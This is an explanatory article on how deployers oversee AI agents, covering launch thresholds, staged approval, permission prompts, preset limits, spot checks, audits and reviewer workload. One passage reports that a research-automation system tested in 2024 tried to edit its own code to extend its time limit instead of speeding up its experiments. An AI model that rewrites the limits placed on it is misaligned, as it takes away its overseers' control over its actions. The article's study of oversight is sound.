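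By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. If the flies average 12 millimetres a second and the chosen one moves at 12.3, a test that allows a 5% error will pass the agent. If the chosen fly in the next experiment moves at 20, the same method gives a badly wrong result. A threshold for launch is therefore more informative if the agent has to meet it on many different data sets, or if someone inspects its method on a few of them.

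The instructions also affect how well an agent performs. The researchers disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. Their supervisor worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble the pieces. A short prompt is closer to what many scientists would write, but it leaves more for the agent to get wrong. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt. A deployer who tests an agent with an expert's instructions may overestimate how well it will work for other users.

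### Moving from approval to automation

A deployer can release an agent in stages, with staff approving its actions until its record is good enough. But the record measures how often staff disagreed with the agent rather than how often the agent was wrong.

Suppose a company lets its refund bot act alone once staff override no more than 1% of its decisions. Suppose also that staff never override a correct decision. If they catch 80% of errors, an override rate of 1% means that the bot is wrong 1.25% of the time. If they catch only 20%, it is wrong 5% of the time. If staff over-rely on the bot and approve everything without reading it, the override rate falls to zero and the bot passes, whatever its error rate.

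The company could instead have someone grade a random sample without seeing the bot's decision first. It could also start by letting the bot act alone on 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly requests. If the bot is wrong 5% of the time, it would make about 50 errors that month instead of 5,000. An audit of 300 of those requests would find about 15 errors, compared with three if the error rate were 1%, so the company would have good reason to stop letting the bot act alone.

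A heavy workload can also lead reviewers to check less before anyone has shown that less review is safe, as happened at the software company whose pull requests tripled.

### Approvals and limits while an agent works

If users had to approve every step, an agent would lose much of its benefit, so developers often require approval only for actions that could do harm. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence" and that they could interrupt it at any time.

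Passi and Singh argue that such controls are easy to add but often useless without better information. A user who doesn't know what the agent has done so far can't tell when to pause it. Permission prompts are most useful when the user can judge the action from the prompt alone. "Pay £400 to this account?" is easier to assess than "Run this script?"

Users can also set limits before the agent starts, such as which folders it can open or how much computing time it can use. Passi and Singh describe a system for automating research that the software company Sakana AI tested in 2024. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. As with payment caps, users have to set these limits where the agent can't change them.

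A well-chosen check can spare the user from watching everything. In another of the lab's tasks, an agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, began with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, he can see at a glance that something is wrong with the data or the analysis.

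The graph doesn't show every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If the agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the legs still alternate and the graph still looks plausible. The lab needs a separate check, such as comparing the labels with a few frames that someone has labelled by hand.

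### Audits and incident reports

Checking an agent's work afterwards avoids the time pressure, but there may be too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, possibly longer than answering the question by hand. Reading the agents' own summary would be quicker, but it might be incomplete or wrong.

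Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the fruit-fly task, a researcher could click on the group average and see that it came from one fly. They also recommend that, before adopting an agent, deployers secure access to the relevant records and decide what counts as an incident and who can demand an independent review. Incidents should include faulty methods as well as visible harm. Under that definition, the lab would report the fruit-fly error even though the final figures were acceptable, and other users could check their own results for the same shortcut.

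These recommendations follow from the fieldwork, but Passi and Singh didn't test whether they reduce errors. Their claim that agents will always need human oversight is too broad if it means checking every task. When errors are rare, minor and easy to undo, checking every task can take more effort than fixing the errors. Incident reports are still useful, because they can show that errors have become more frequent or more serious than the deployer assumed.

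Deployers also have to give reviewers enough time and the authority to act. If one person oversees 200 agent tasks in an eight-hour day, they have 2.4 minutes for each. In that day, they could read the full records of only 16 tasks like the one about presidents' birthplaces. The deployer can hire more reviewers, make the records easier to check or have the reviewer examine only some of the tasks. If it does none of these, the reviewer is responsible for about 184 tasks a day whose records they don't have time to read.
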